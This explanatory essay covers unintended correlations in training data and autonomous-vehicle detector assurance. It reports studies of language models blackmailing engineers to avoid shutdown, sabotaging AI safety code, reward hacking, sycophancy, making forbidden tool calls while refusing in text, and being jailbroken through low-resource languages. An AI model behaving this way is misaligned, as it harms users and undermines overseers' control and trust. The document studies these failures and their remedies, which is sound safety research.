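The third row shows the fault most clearly. Replacing words with their opposites, as in "Where is Paris undefined?", should change the answer, but it made almost no difference when the question kept the usual pattern. The pattern alone was not enough, since accuracy fell to 13% when the words were random. The paper's most striking example, in which a model answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", is therefore not typical of this experiment. Using a larger model did not reduce the drop for the training wording, which was 51 points for the smallest model and 54 for the largest.

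The evidence on commercial models is weaker. When GPT-4o judged whether short messages were positive or negative, its accuracy on synonym versions was 69% with familiar patterns and 36% with unfamiliar ones. But Shaib and colleagues did not know which patterns GPT-4o had seen in training, so they counted a pattern as familiar if the model answered correctly with its exact wording. A near-copy of a wording that failed is likely to fail too, so some of the drop comes from how they sorted the patterns. They call these results speculative because they could not confirm that GPT-4o had trained on the dataset.

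The same correlation can affect refusals. OLMo-2's fine-tuning data included a set of step-by-step reasoning tasks that contained no refusals. When the team put a sentence from those tasks before each of 1,000 harmful requests, the model's refusal rate fell from 40% to 2.5%. Sentences from mathematics tasks had mixed effects and in one version raised the rate to 78.5%, so unfamiliar patterns do not always weaken refusals. The team recommends varying the sentence patterns within each subject, which is the same crossed design that engineers would use for cameras and labels.

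### Rewards for length and agreement

Developers cannot ask a person to judge every answer a model produces during reinforcement learning, so they train a reward model to predict people's judgements. It gives each answer a score, r, and the usual formula for the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Suppose people choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. The reward model fits these choices best by scoring the longer answer ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 higher. The language model can then gain 0.41 by writing more, without improving the content. Because training reinforces whatever raises the score, people's mild preference for longer answers can become a strong tendency in the model to write them.

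In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal and colleagues found that rewarding length alone reproduced most of the improvement that reinforcement learning from human preferences had brought in their experiments. Sharma and colleagues found a similar problem with agreement in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). People were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views, and both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written answer that agreed with the user's mistake over a correct one. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model too agreeable, and said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed to the problem.

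These findings show how the fault arises, but they concern models from 2023 to 2025 and do not measure how strongly current models favour length or agreement.

Developers can correct for length by estimating its effect statistically and subtracting it. In 2024, Dubois and colleagues applied this to AlpacaEval, an automatic comparison of language models, by estimating which answer would win if both were equally long. Its rankings then agreed more closely with those from human votes. Developers can also collect pairs in which the longer or more agreeable answer is worse, which directly adds examples of under-sampled combinations.

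Neither method determines how much length should count. A longer answer may contain a warning that a shorter one omits, and a user may be right. Removing every link between length and reward would penalise some good answers, just as removing every link between crossings and pedestrians would discard information a car's planner could use.

### Safety training that covered chat but not tools

Developers also use fine-tuning to teach a model to refuse harmful requests and behave honestly. Until recently, most of the data for this consisted of conversations. But an agent also issues tool calls, which are structured commands that make a program do something, such as send an email or open a patient's record. If the safety data contain no tool calls, the cell "harmful opportunity, tools available" is empty.

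MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic showed the consequence in November 2025, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks where cheating earned the reward. The model learnt to cheat, and it also misbehaved in unrelated tests, including one where it tried to sabotage code for AI safety research 12% of the time. Safety training on chat-like prompts produced good behaviour in chat, but the misalignment persisted in agentic tasks. More varied safety training was an effective remedy.

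*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail on what kind of data fills the gap. Anthropic's Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Nearly all the safety data for these models had been chat without tool calls. The team fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different datasets and measured how often each version misbehaved in three fictional scenarios (blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime).

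| Additional training data | Size | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the model behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also explains its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Chats in which it advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

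The data in the second row consisted of some 10,000 situations very like the tests, all with the right behaviour, yet training on them removed less than a third of the misalignment. If the only problem had been a missing cell, the improvement should have been large. The last row is even harder to explain by counting contexts, because those data contained only conversations in which the user, not the model, faced the dilemma. The content of the answers mattered more than the setting. When the team left out a final step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate was 19%.

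The team added tool definitions to its chat-based safety exercises and varied the system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a user's request. These changes substantially reduced misalignment, even though the tools were of no use for the requests. A team can therefore fill part of a gap without reproducing the missing situations exactly.

Kutasov and colleagues think that a model reverts to behavior learned in pretraining in situations that safety training doesn't cover well enough. Much writing about AI is science fiction in which an AI turns on its makers, so a model may treat a dramatic scenario as the opening of such a story. Two results support this. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles and on stories about well-behaved AIs lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although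 the stories were not about blackmail.

The same company supplied the models, the training data and the tests. A model can also do well on three scenarios without being safe in others. Models trained directly on scenarios like the tests had a blackmail rate near zero but still misbehaved in situations very different from their training data. In a later study of simulated deployments, Anthropic still found agents behaving in concerning ways.

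### Refusing in words and acting anyway

*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) measured the gap between what models say in chat and what they do with tools, without access to their training data. It gave six commercial and open models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, harmful requests in fields such as finance and pharmaceuticals, and counted the runs in which a model made the forbidden tool call but refused the request in its final text. Even when the system prompt told the models to check that every action was authorised, 219 such runs remained. The wording of the system prompt changed the share of runs without a forbidden call by 21 percentage points for the most robust model and 57 for the most sensitive.

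Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, compared five open models on the same requests with and without tools. Of the harmful requests that a model had refused in chat, between 10% (Command R 7B) and 52% (Qwen3-14B) led to an unsafe tool call. Command R's figure is low because it called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. The versions of the requests with tools also named specific tools, so some of the gap between chat and tool use may be due to the wording.

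The team then looked for a cause inside the networks and found a signal, a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes harmful from harmless requests in chat. This signal was weaker in four of the five models when tools were available, and in all five a weaker signal predicted an unsafe call. Restoring the signal to its level in chat prevented between 13% and 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, mostly by stopping the model from using tools at all. Refusal training therefore carries over only partly to tool calls, and the weaker signal explains some of the failure but not all of it.

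Neither study varied the training data, so neither can show that a shortage of tool calls in that data caused the gap. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) describes a pilot that changed the training. Teaching a model to refuse in text sometimes also reduced harmful tool calls, without harming the legitimate behaviour the pilot tested. But the method did not work cleanly on every model, and the pilot ran the training only once per model.

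Training data can have a similar gap in its coverage of languages. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Yong and colleagues translated harmful English requests into languages that are rare in training data. GPT-4 gave harmful help for about half the requests in Zulu, compared with less than 1% in English. The figure was 79% when they counted a request as successful if it worked in any of several rare languages. GPT-4 had evidently learnt enough Zulu in pretraining to understand the requests, so its failures probably came from a shortage of Zulu in the safety data. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and these rates should not be applied to current models. The test remains useful because a developer can translate an existing set of requests and compare refusal rates between languages.

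### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also spread a fault to situations absent from the data. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, and some of these answers expressed hostility to humans.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced and extended the effect. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, such as health, law and car maintenance. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on either correct or incorrect answers and tested it on 44 unrelated prompts. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent towards humans or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Incorrect answers in every field caused misalignment, and correct ones did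 not. A model trained on bad advice about cars suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones.

The team also found the effect in a version of GPT-4o without safety training, and in reasoning models that it rewarded for wrong answers. The second result is important because demonstrations written by a language model told to give bad answers might contain traces of that instruction, while a reward is only a number and cannot contain nearly as much information.

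The effect is less reliable under more ordinary conditions. When people had written the training data, the OpenAI team found broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Cheating on real programming tasks increased deception and sabotage of oversight but did not cause broad misalignment.

The UK AI Security Institute used open models to try to reproduce Anthropic's result on cheating. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) report in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* that the models usually learnt to cheat, but the misalignment that followed was inconsistent. When the prompt described the possible cheats, the most misaligned models had average misalignment scores of only 4% to 6.4%. One model, which had learnt about the cheats from documents, framed a colleague in 65% of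 runs of one test. However, its overall score was 12.8%, and a comparable model that could not cheat had also drifted towards misalignment. In two larger models, training on documents about cheating raised misalignment before any reinforcement learning, which Anthropic had not found in its own model.

Ordinary data can limit emergent misalignment. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports on six models fine-tuned on risky financial advice, dangerous sports advice or bad medical advice, with ordinary conversations making up half of the data. Only one showed significant emergent misalignment, at 18%, although earlier work had found that all three kinds of advice caused it. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI also reversed the effect in a model trained on insecure code, which stopped giving misaligned answers after further training on 200 benign examples.

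### Inoculation prompting

Sometimes developers want one behaviour from a dataset but not another that comes with it. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) took school mathematics problems and wrote all the answers in Spanish and in capital letters. A model fine-tuned on these examples learns both habits. To teach only the capitals, the team added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example and left the answers unchanged. When tested without that instruction, the model answered other questions in English, still often in capitals. Training with an instruction about capitals instead had the opposite result.

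Gradient starvation, in which examples that a model already gets right change it little, may explain why this works. The adjustment shrinks with 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct output. For example, if the instruction raises the probability of a Spanish answer from 0.1% to 95%, 1 − p falls from 0.999 to 0.05.

| | Probability of Spanish | Loss, −ln p | 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|
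| No instruction | 0.1% | 6.91 | 0.999 |
| "You always speak in Spanish" | 95% | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The instruction reduces the pressure to learn Spanish by about 95%, while the pressure to learn capitals stays high. Inoculation thus deliberately uses gradient starvation by giving the model an easy explanation for the unwanted habit. It also adds an intentional correlation between the instruction and the habit, and developers then leave the instruction out when people use the model.

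Tan and colleagues tested the method on emergent misalignment by adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples. This greatly reduced misaligned answers in three settings, including insecure code, while the models still learnt the narrow behaviour. A control instruction that resembled an effective one but did not mention errors in the code did not reduce them, so the meaning of the instruction matters. Anthropic's November 2025 study reported that an instruction that made cheating acceptable largely removed the misalignment elsewhere, although the model went on cheating.

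A second paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), by Wichers and colleagues, tested whether developers can predict the result. In a small experiment, a model was trained on answers that were both playful and brief. When it was instructed to be brief during training, it became almost as playful as it did with ordinary training but picked up almost none of the brevity. How strongly an instruction affected the original model helped to predict how well it would work in training. Some instructions overshot and pushed the trained model away from the behaviour they described.

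The method is also sensitive to small changes in wording. In the insecure-code experiment, instructions that mentioned malice worked better than those that mentioned only evil. Tan and colleagues also found that a system prompt about writing code could still bring out misaligned answers in a model they had inoculated. Their experiments covered only training on demonstrations. Golechha and colleagues tried six versions of the instruction on one model in reinforcement learning, and the highest misalignment on two tests occurred with inoculation prompts. They used a training setting that they later found tends to produce less misalignment, so the result is unclear and does not refute the method.

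### Whether this is still an unintended correlation

CoinRun and the sentence patterns fit the term "unintended correlation" well, because the coin's position and the grammar of a question each predict the right output in training but not elsewhere. Emergent misalignment fits less well, because all 6,000 programming answers in the original dataset were insecure. Whether an answer is insecure never varies, so it has zero mutual information with any attribute, and an audit of the fine-tuning data would find no correlation.

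If there is a correlation, it is probably in the pretraining text. In stories and online discussions, people who deliberately give harmful advice tend to behave badly in other ways too, and a model can learn that these traits go together. Fine-tuning on bad advice may then strengthen the other traits as well. Wang and colleagues found evidence for this in GPT-4o. They used a second network to break its internal activity into 2.1 million features and looked for those that became more active after harmful fine-tuning. One was associated with toxic characters. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

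A result from Tan and colleagues makes it less clear where this explanation applies. They also produced emergent misalignment by training a model to express harmless but unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model still associates such tastes with malice, and the success of the "malicious, evil" instruction in this case is consistent with that. But if almost any unusual trait can count as a sign of a bad character, the explanation predicts little.

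Another explanation is that a broad rule is easier to learn than a narrow one. "Give bad answers" fits the data as well as "give bad answers about code", and simplicity bias may favour the broader rule. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for training schedules that would lead to a narrower result, but found no strong examples of runs that fitted the training data as well and stayed better aligned elsewhere. They could also predict from a model's internal activity before fine-tuning which questions it would later answer badly, so the model's existing associations matter too.

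Under-sampling may be the simplest description. The fine-tuning data contain no ordinary questions with ordinary answers, so training does not penalise a model for becoming malicious outside programming. This explains why mixing conversations into the data helps and why 200 benign examples can undo the malicious behaviour, but not why the model becomes malicious rather than careless or unchanged, which the data would equally permit.

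These explanations are compatible, since associations from pretraining could affect the model's behavior where the fine-tuning data has a gap. In Anthropic's experiments, stories about well-behaved AIs changed what the model did in situations the stories did not describe, which supports a role for pretraining. A more direct test would pretrain two models, one on ordinary text and one on text in which bad advice and malice are unrelated, then fine-tune both on the same insecure code. If the association is the cause, only the first model should become broadly malicious.

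## Deciding when the data are good enough

No dataset removes every error, so engineers need a rule for when to stop collecting. In the University of York post, Gauerhof proposes asking which behaviour is acceptable and which leads to a failure, and notes that the answer may depend on the components that process the detector's output. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) defines a safety-related failure as a wrong output that later processing does not compensate for well enough to prevent an unsafe action. Under this definition, the same detector error can be a failure in one car but not in another, because their later processing differs.

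### Errors that the rest of the car can absorb

A tracking component follows each object from frame to frame. If it requires three matching detections before it reports a person, it will ignore a dustbin that the detector misclassifies as a person in a single frame. At 30 frames a second, three frames take a tenth of a second, during which a car at 60 km/h travels 1.7 metres. The tracker can also keep following a person whom the detector misses for one frame. A fusion component, which combines the camera's data with radar or lidar, can correct a box that is half a metre out of place.

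Burton notes that such processing may filter out scattered errors but works less well on consecutive ones. Missed objects can also be harder to catch than false alarms, because a plausibility check can examine only objects the detector reported, and finding a missed one requires another source of information. Developers may therefore accept some scattered false alarms to reduce misses.

Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues, in *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, show how much depends on the pattern of errors. Their detector has to stop a robot arm when a person comes near. On a deliberately difficult test set it missed 1,897 of 7,532 labelled people, or about 25%, while the limit was 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour. They calculated that combining nine consecutive frames would be enough, since

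0.2518⁹ ≈ 0.000004,

but only if the errors are independent. They probably are not, because a person crouching to tie a shoe, one of the poses that caused trouble, looks almost the same in all nine frames.

The calculation also compares a probability per nine frames with a limit per hour. At 30 frames a second, an hour has 12,000 groups of nine frames. If a person were always in view, the detector would miss them in about 0.05 groups per hour, even with independent errors. That is nearly 5,000 times the limit, although not every missed group would cause an injury.

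Later components can also make an error worse, as when Uber's test car discarded Elaine Herzberg's earlier positions each time its classification of her changed.

### From missed stop signs to limits on a detector

In a use case that the British standards body BSI published in January 2025, Hawkins shows how engineers can turn vehicle-level risks into limits on a detector. He applies ISO/PAS 8800 to a component that finds stop signs. He divides the number of stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles by the number it is likely to encounter over that distance, which gives the acceptable probability of missing any one sign. Hawkins gives no figures for this step, but if the limit were one miss in 100,000 miles and the car encountered 50 stop signs per 1,000 miles, it could miss one sign in 5,000, or 0.02%.

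The engineers then work out how many frames the car's decision component needs to recognise a sign, and how far away the car must be to stop comfortably. From this they set the first requirement, that the detector must be right in 95% of frames in which a stop sign on the car's path is within 80 metres. The distance depends on speed and braking. A car travelling at about 69 km/h can stop within 80 metres if it starts braking after one second and then slows by 3 metres per second each second. On faster roads the detector would need a longer range.

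The second requirement limits false detections, because an unnecessary stop can cause a rear-end collision. Its wording is ambiguous, but it probably means that the detector must report no stop sign in at least 99% of frames that don't contain one. At 30 frames a second, a detector could meet this limit and still report a false stop sign in 1,080 frames every hour. That rate is tolerable only if other components filter out nearly all the false detections.

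Under the third requirement, the detector must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. Otherwise the car might respond to a sign that applies only to vehicles leaving the motorway.

The 95% limit does not control how errors are distributed. Suppose two detectors each approach 1,000 stop signs at 60 km/h. The last 80 metres take 4.8 seconds, or 144 frames per sign.

| | Frames missed | Signs missed in every frame |
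|---|---|---|
| Detector A misses 5% of frames at random | about 7,200 of 144,000 | practically none |
| Detector B never sees 50 of the signs | 7,200 of 144,000 | 50 |

Both detectors are right in 95% of frames, but B would miss one stop sign in 20. If the 50 signs it missed were all partly hidden by branches, the cause could be a gap in the training data. The requirement therefore needs a second condition, such as a maximum number of consecutive misses per sign. Burton includes limits of this kind among the safety properties that engineers can specify.

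Hawkins combines the three requirements into one threshold for the network, a mean average precision (mAP) of at least 0.90. For a single kind of sign, average precision is the area under a curve that plots precision against recall, the share of signs found. A detector that finds 90% of the signs and raises no false alarms scores 0.90, so it would pass even though the first requirement allows it to miss only 5%. This is why engineers need to justify the threshold against all three requirements, as Hawkins asks. Kurzidem and colleagues warn that a high mAP can also hide systematic errors.

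### The road-sign data and the safety argument

The conditions in which the detector has to reach this score determine what data are needed. Hawkins lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. These give 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, or 74,304 across 43 classes of sign. The dataset has about 52,000 images. Even if each image showed a different combination, more than 22,000 would be missing, although merging classes and ruling out impossible combinations would reduce that number.

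The images come from German roads, but the car is meant for the UK. The team removed signs that do not apply in the UK, which meets the requirement that every sign in the data be found on UK roads. However, this added no British signs, and 43 classes cannot cover all the signs in the UK regulations. The team accepted images from a different camera than the car's because its performance was comparable and its resolution identical. To check the labels, they trained the annotators and inspected a random sample of the boxes.

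The dataset had too few images with heavy rain, so the team added synthetic ones. They used simple mathematical models for fog and generative AI for rain and glare, and inspected a random sample of the generated images. The additions increase the number of heavy-rain images, but the evidence about heavy rain now depends partly on how realistic the generated rain is.

The separate verification data included extra images at the extremes of each condition, and combinations that human drivers find difficult, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. The chosen model kept an mAP of 0.9 up to a haze level of 0.5 on an artificial scale. To use this result on the road, engineers would need to know what visibility in metres corresponds to 0.5. Hawkins wants the detector to be at least as good in fog as a competent human driver, and the haze test alone cannot establish that.

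The test results go into the safety argument, along with the requirements, the data and the choice of model. In *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues identify six points where such an argument needs further justification. The three that concern data and test results require engineers to argue that the training data are sufficient for the required performance, that the test data represent the inputs and can reveal relevant faults, and that the results support a claim about untested inputs.

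### How many encounters a claim requires

An encounter is one approach to one sign or person, and the detector misses it if the car does not receive a usable detection in time. Let p be the true miss rate. The probability of no misses in n independent encounters is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

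To show a miss rate below 1%, a team therefore needs 299 encounters without a miss. If it observes one miss, it needs 473 encounters in total, and if it observes two, it needs 628. The invented target of 0.02% per stop sign would require about 15,000 encounters without a miss, or 300,000 miles at 50 signs per 1,000 miles.

A detector that is good enough can still easily fail such a test. One with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 encounters without a miss. To pass reliably, engineers need either a detector much better than the limit or a longer test.

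Frames are not a substitute for encounters. If m frames show the same sign and their errors have a correlation of ρ, they provide about as much information as

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent frames. With 144 frames and a correlation of 0.9, the result is 1.1. Three hundred frames could come from two or three signs, and driving past the same sign on 300 mornings would not provide 300 independent encounters either.

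The 16,856 road-sign cells from the AMLAS example would need about 5 million encounters in total, at 299 per cell. Even then, some bad cells would pass by luck. If the true miss rate were exactly 1% in every cell, about 840 would show no misses.

### Ranking, merging and excluding cells

Teams can reduce the work by testing the most hazardous cells first. For each cell, they can estimate

risk = frequency of encounters × miss rate × chance that a miss causes a crash × harm.

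A car that overlooks a parking sign may get a fine, but one that overlooks a stop sign may hit somebody. Testing only stop signs leaves 392 of the 16,856 cells. The team can then merge cells in which the detector behaves alike, and exclude conditions in which the car will not drive. For example:

| Step | Cells | Encounters without a miss |
|---|---|---|
| All 43 kinds of sign | 16,856 | 5,039,944 |
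| Stop signs only | 392 | 117,208 |
| Seven times of day merged into three light levels, and eight levels of occlusion into three | 63 | 18,837 |
| Heavy fog and heavy snow excluded | 45 | 13,455 |

Ranking by frequency can neglect people who are rare in the data. Wheelchair users may account for few of a fleet's encounters, but each of them faces the detector's miss rate for wheelchair users every time they cross. A team can prevent this by setting a maximum miss rate for every group, however rare.

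If 2% of the encounters in a merged cell involve badly hidden signs, the detector could miss half of those signs while missing only 1% overall. Engineers therefore need a reason to expect the detector to behave similarly across the conditions they merge, such as a physical explanation or similar errors in a pilot test. A small pilot is weak evidence because it may contain only a few examples of each condition.

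Narrowing the ODD leaves fewer conditions to test, but the car must be able to recognise when it is outside the ODD. In Hawkins's design, a component that processes images before they reach the detector can reject those that are too dark or noisy, and the car can then enter a safe state. Hawkins suggests that engineers could respond to the verification results by allowing driving only up to a certain level of fog. But fog can thicken during a journey, so the car still needs a way to stop safely when the fog exceeds that level.

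Engineers can also lower the car's speed in bad weather, which Burton classes as a measure outside the learned component. Halving the speed cuts the braking distance to a quarter, so the detector can find people later, when they look larger in the image.

### Monitoring inputs that nobody listed

Engineers cannot identify every variation a system will meet, as Gauerhof and colleagues accept in their 2020 workshop paper. They propose adding FACER, which monitors the network's behaviour while the car is driving. In her dissertation, Gauerhof explains that FACER learns to detect several kinds of noise that can distort the data. A second method, ReverseVAE, detects inputs outside the distribution of the training data. *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* proposes using estimates of the network's uncertainty for a similar purpose.

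An alarm is useful only if the car can respond safely, for example by slowing down or relying on another sensor. False alarms limit how sensitive a monitor can be. If it wrongly rejects 0.1% of frames at 30 frames a second, it raises 108 false alarms an hour. It may also reject people the detector would have found, as SMIRK's anomaly check did with the construction worker.

These monitors may not catch a shortcut, because a shortcut can fail on inputs that look familiar. People are common in the 10,000 image crops, and so are roads without crossings, so a novelty detector is unlikely to flag a person on such a road. Uncertainty estimates may not reveal the problem either, because a network that has learnt only the crossing rule gives the wrong answer for this person with high confidence.

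A second sensor can help if it does not depend on the same cue. Burton calls the proportion of errors that such measures catch their diagnostic coverage:

remaining miss rate = detector's miss rate × (1 − diagnostic coverage).

When a second sensor backs up a detector, engineers must measure how often it finds what the detector misses. Suppose a camera misses 1% of people and a radar misses 1%. If their errors were independent, both would miss one person in 10,000. But if the radar finds only half of the people the camera misses, perhaps because both have trouble with children behind parked cars, both will miss one person in 200.

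Kurzidem and colleagues use three cameras and a conventional motion detector as a backup. The motion detector does not depend on training images, so it can find a moving person in an unfamiliar pose or protective suit. It would miss someone lying motionless on the floor, and the learned detector may miss that pose too.

Field monitoring continues the test after release, but a lack of reported misses is weaker evidence than a lack of misses. If people discover only 5% of the misses, the team needs about 6,000 encounters without a report to show a miss rate below 1%, compared with 300 if people discovered every miss.

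Hawkins notes that dataset maintenance under ISO/PAS 8800 must take account of faults that engineers observe in use. Engineers also need to update the dataset as new road signs, vehicles and cameras appear. If they retrain the detector on new images, the previous version's record of no misses no longer directly measures the current version's performance. If they choose those images based on the detector's errors on the verification data, they also need fresh verification data.

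### Dataset evidence and tests of the whole car

Engineers can disagree about whether evidence from datasets supports a safety claim at all. One view is that only tests of the whole car can support one, because safety depends on how the car's components work together. Paterson and colleagues accept this premise, writing that engineers can make safety claims only with respect to the system, its environment and its hazards. For example, an audit of the detector's images would not have found the software fault that Waymo blamed for its cars passing school buses.

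Burton and colleagues also point out that test datasets probably share the training data's biases and may not reveal how a network reaches its answers. In one experiment, they covered the lower half of the pedestrians in street images. Parts of the network that had responded to the lower body in at least 80% of cases then did so in no more than 25%. They note that counting misses and false alarms would not have revealed this sensitivity. However, the experiment does not show how often the network would miss people whose legs are hidden.

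Whole-car tests have the same statistical problem on a larger scale. To show by driving alone that a car causes fewer than one death per 100 million miles, a company would need about 300 million miles without a death. Ordinary driving also produces few encounters in the rarest cells, and changing the software weakens the earlier evidence. Burton therefore considers black-box tests of a complex system not enough on their own. He recommends combining measured failure rates with evidence about the model's weaknesses, the design measures and the safeguards that work during driving. In *The Safety of Autonomy*, McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues similarly hold that existing safety processes still apply but need additional methods for machine learning.

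The combined approach is more convincing, although dataset evidence has a limited role in it. Engineers can reject a claim that the data cover driving at night if the dataset has no night scenes. Including night scenes addresses one possible cause of failure, but doesn't show how often the car will fail. Engineers can measure that rate by testing the car, though only in the conditions they try, and the dataset's gaps and correlations can help them choose those conditions. For the 10,000 crops, they would put people on roads without crossings, drive the car past empty crossings, and measure whether it brakes when it should.
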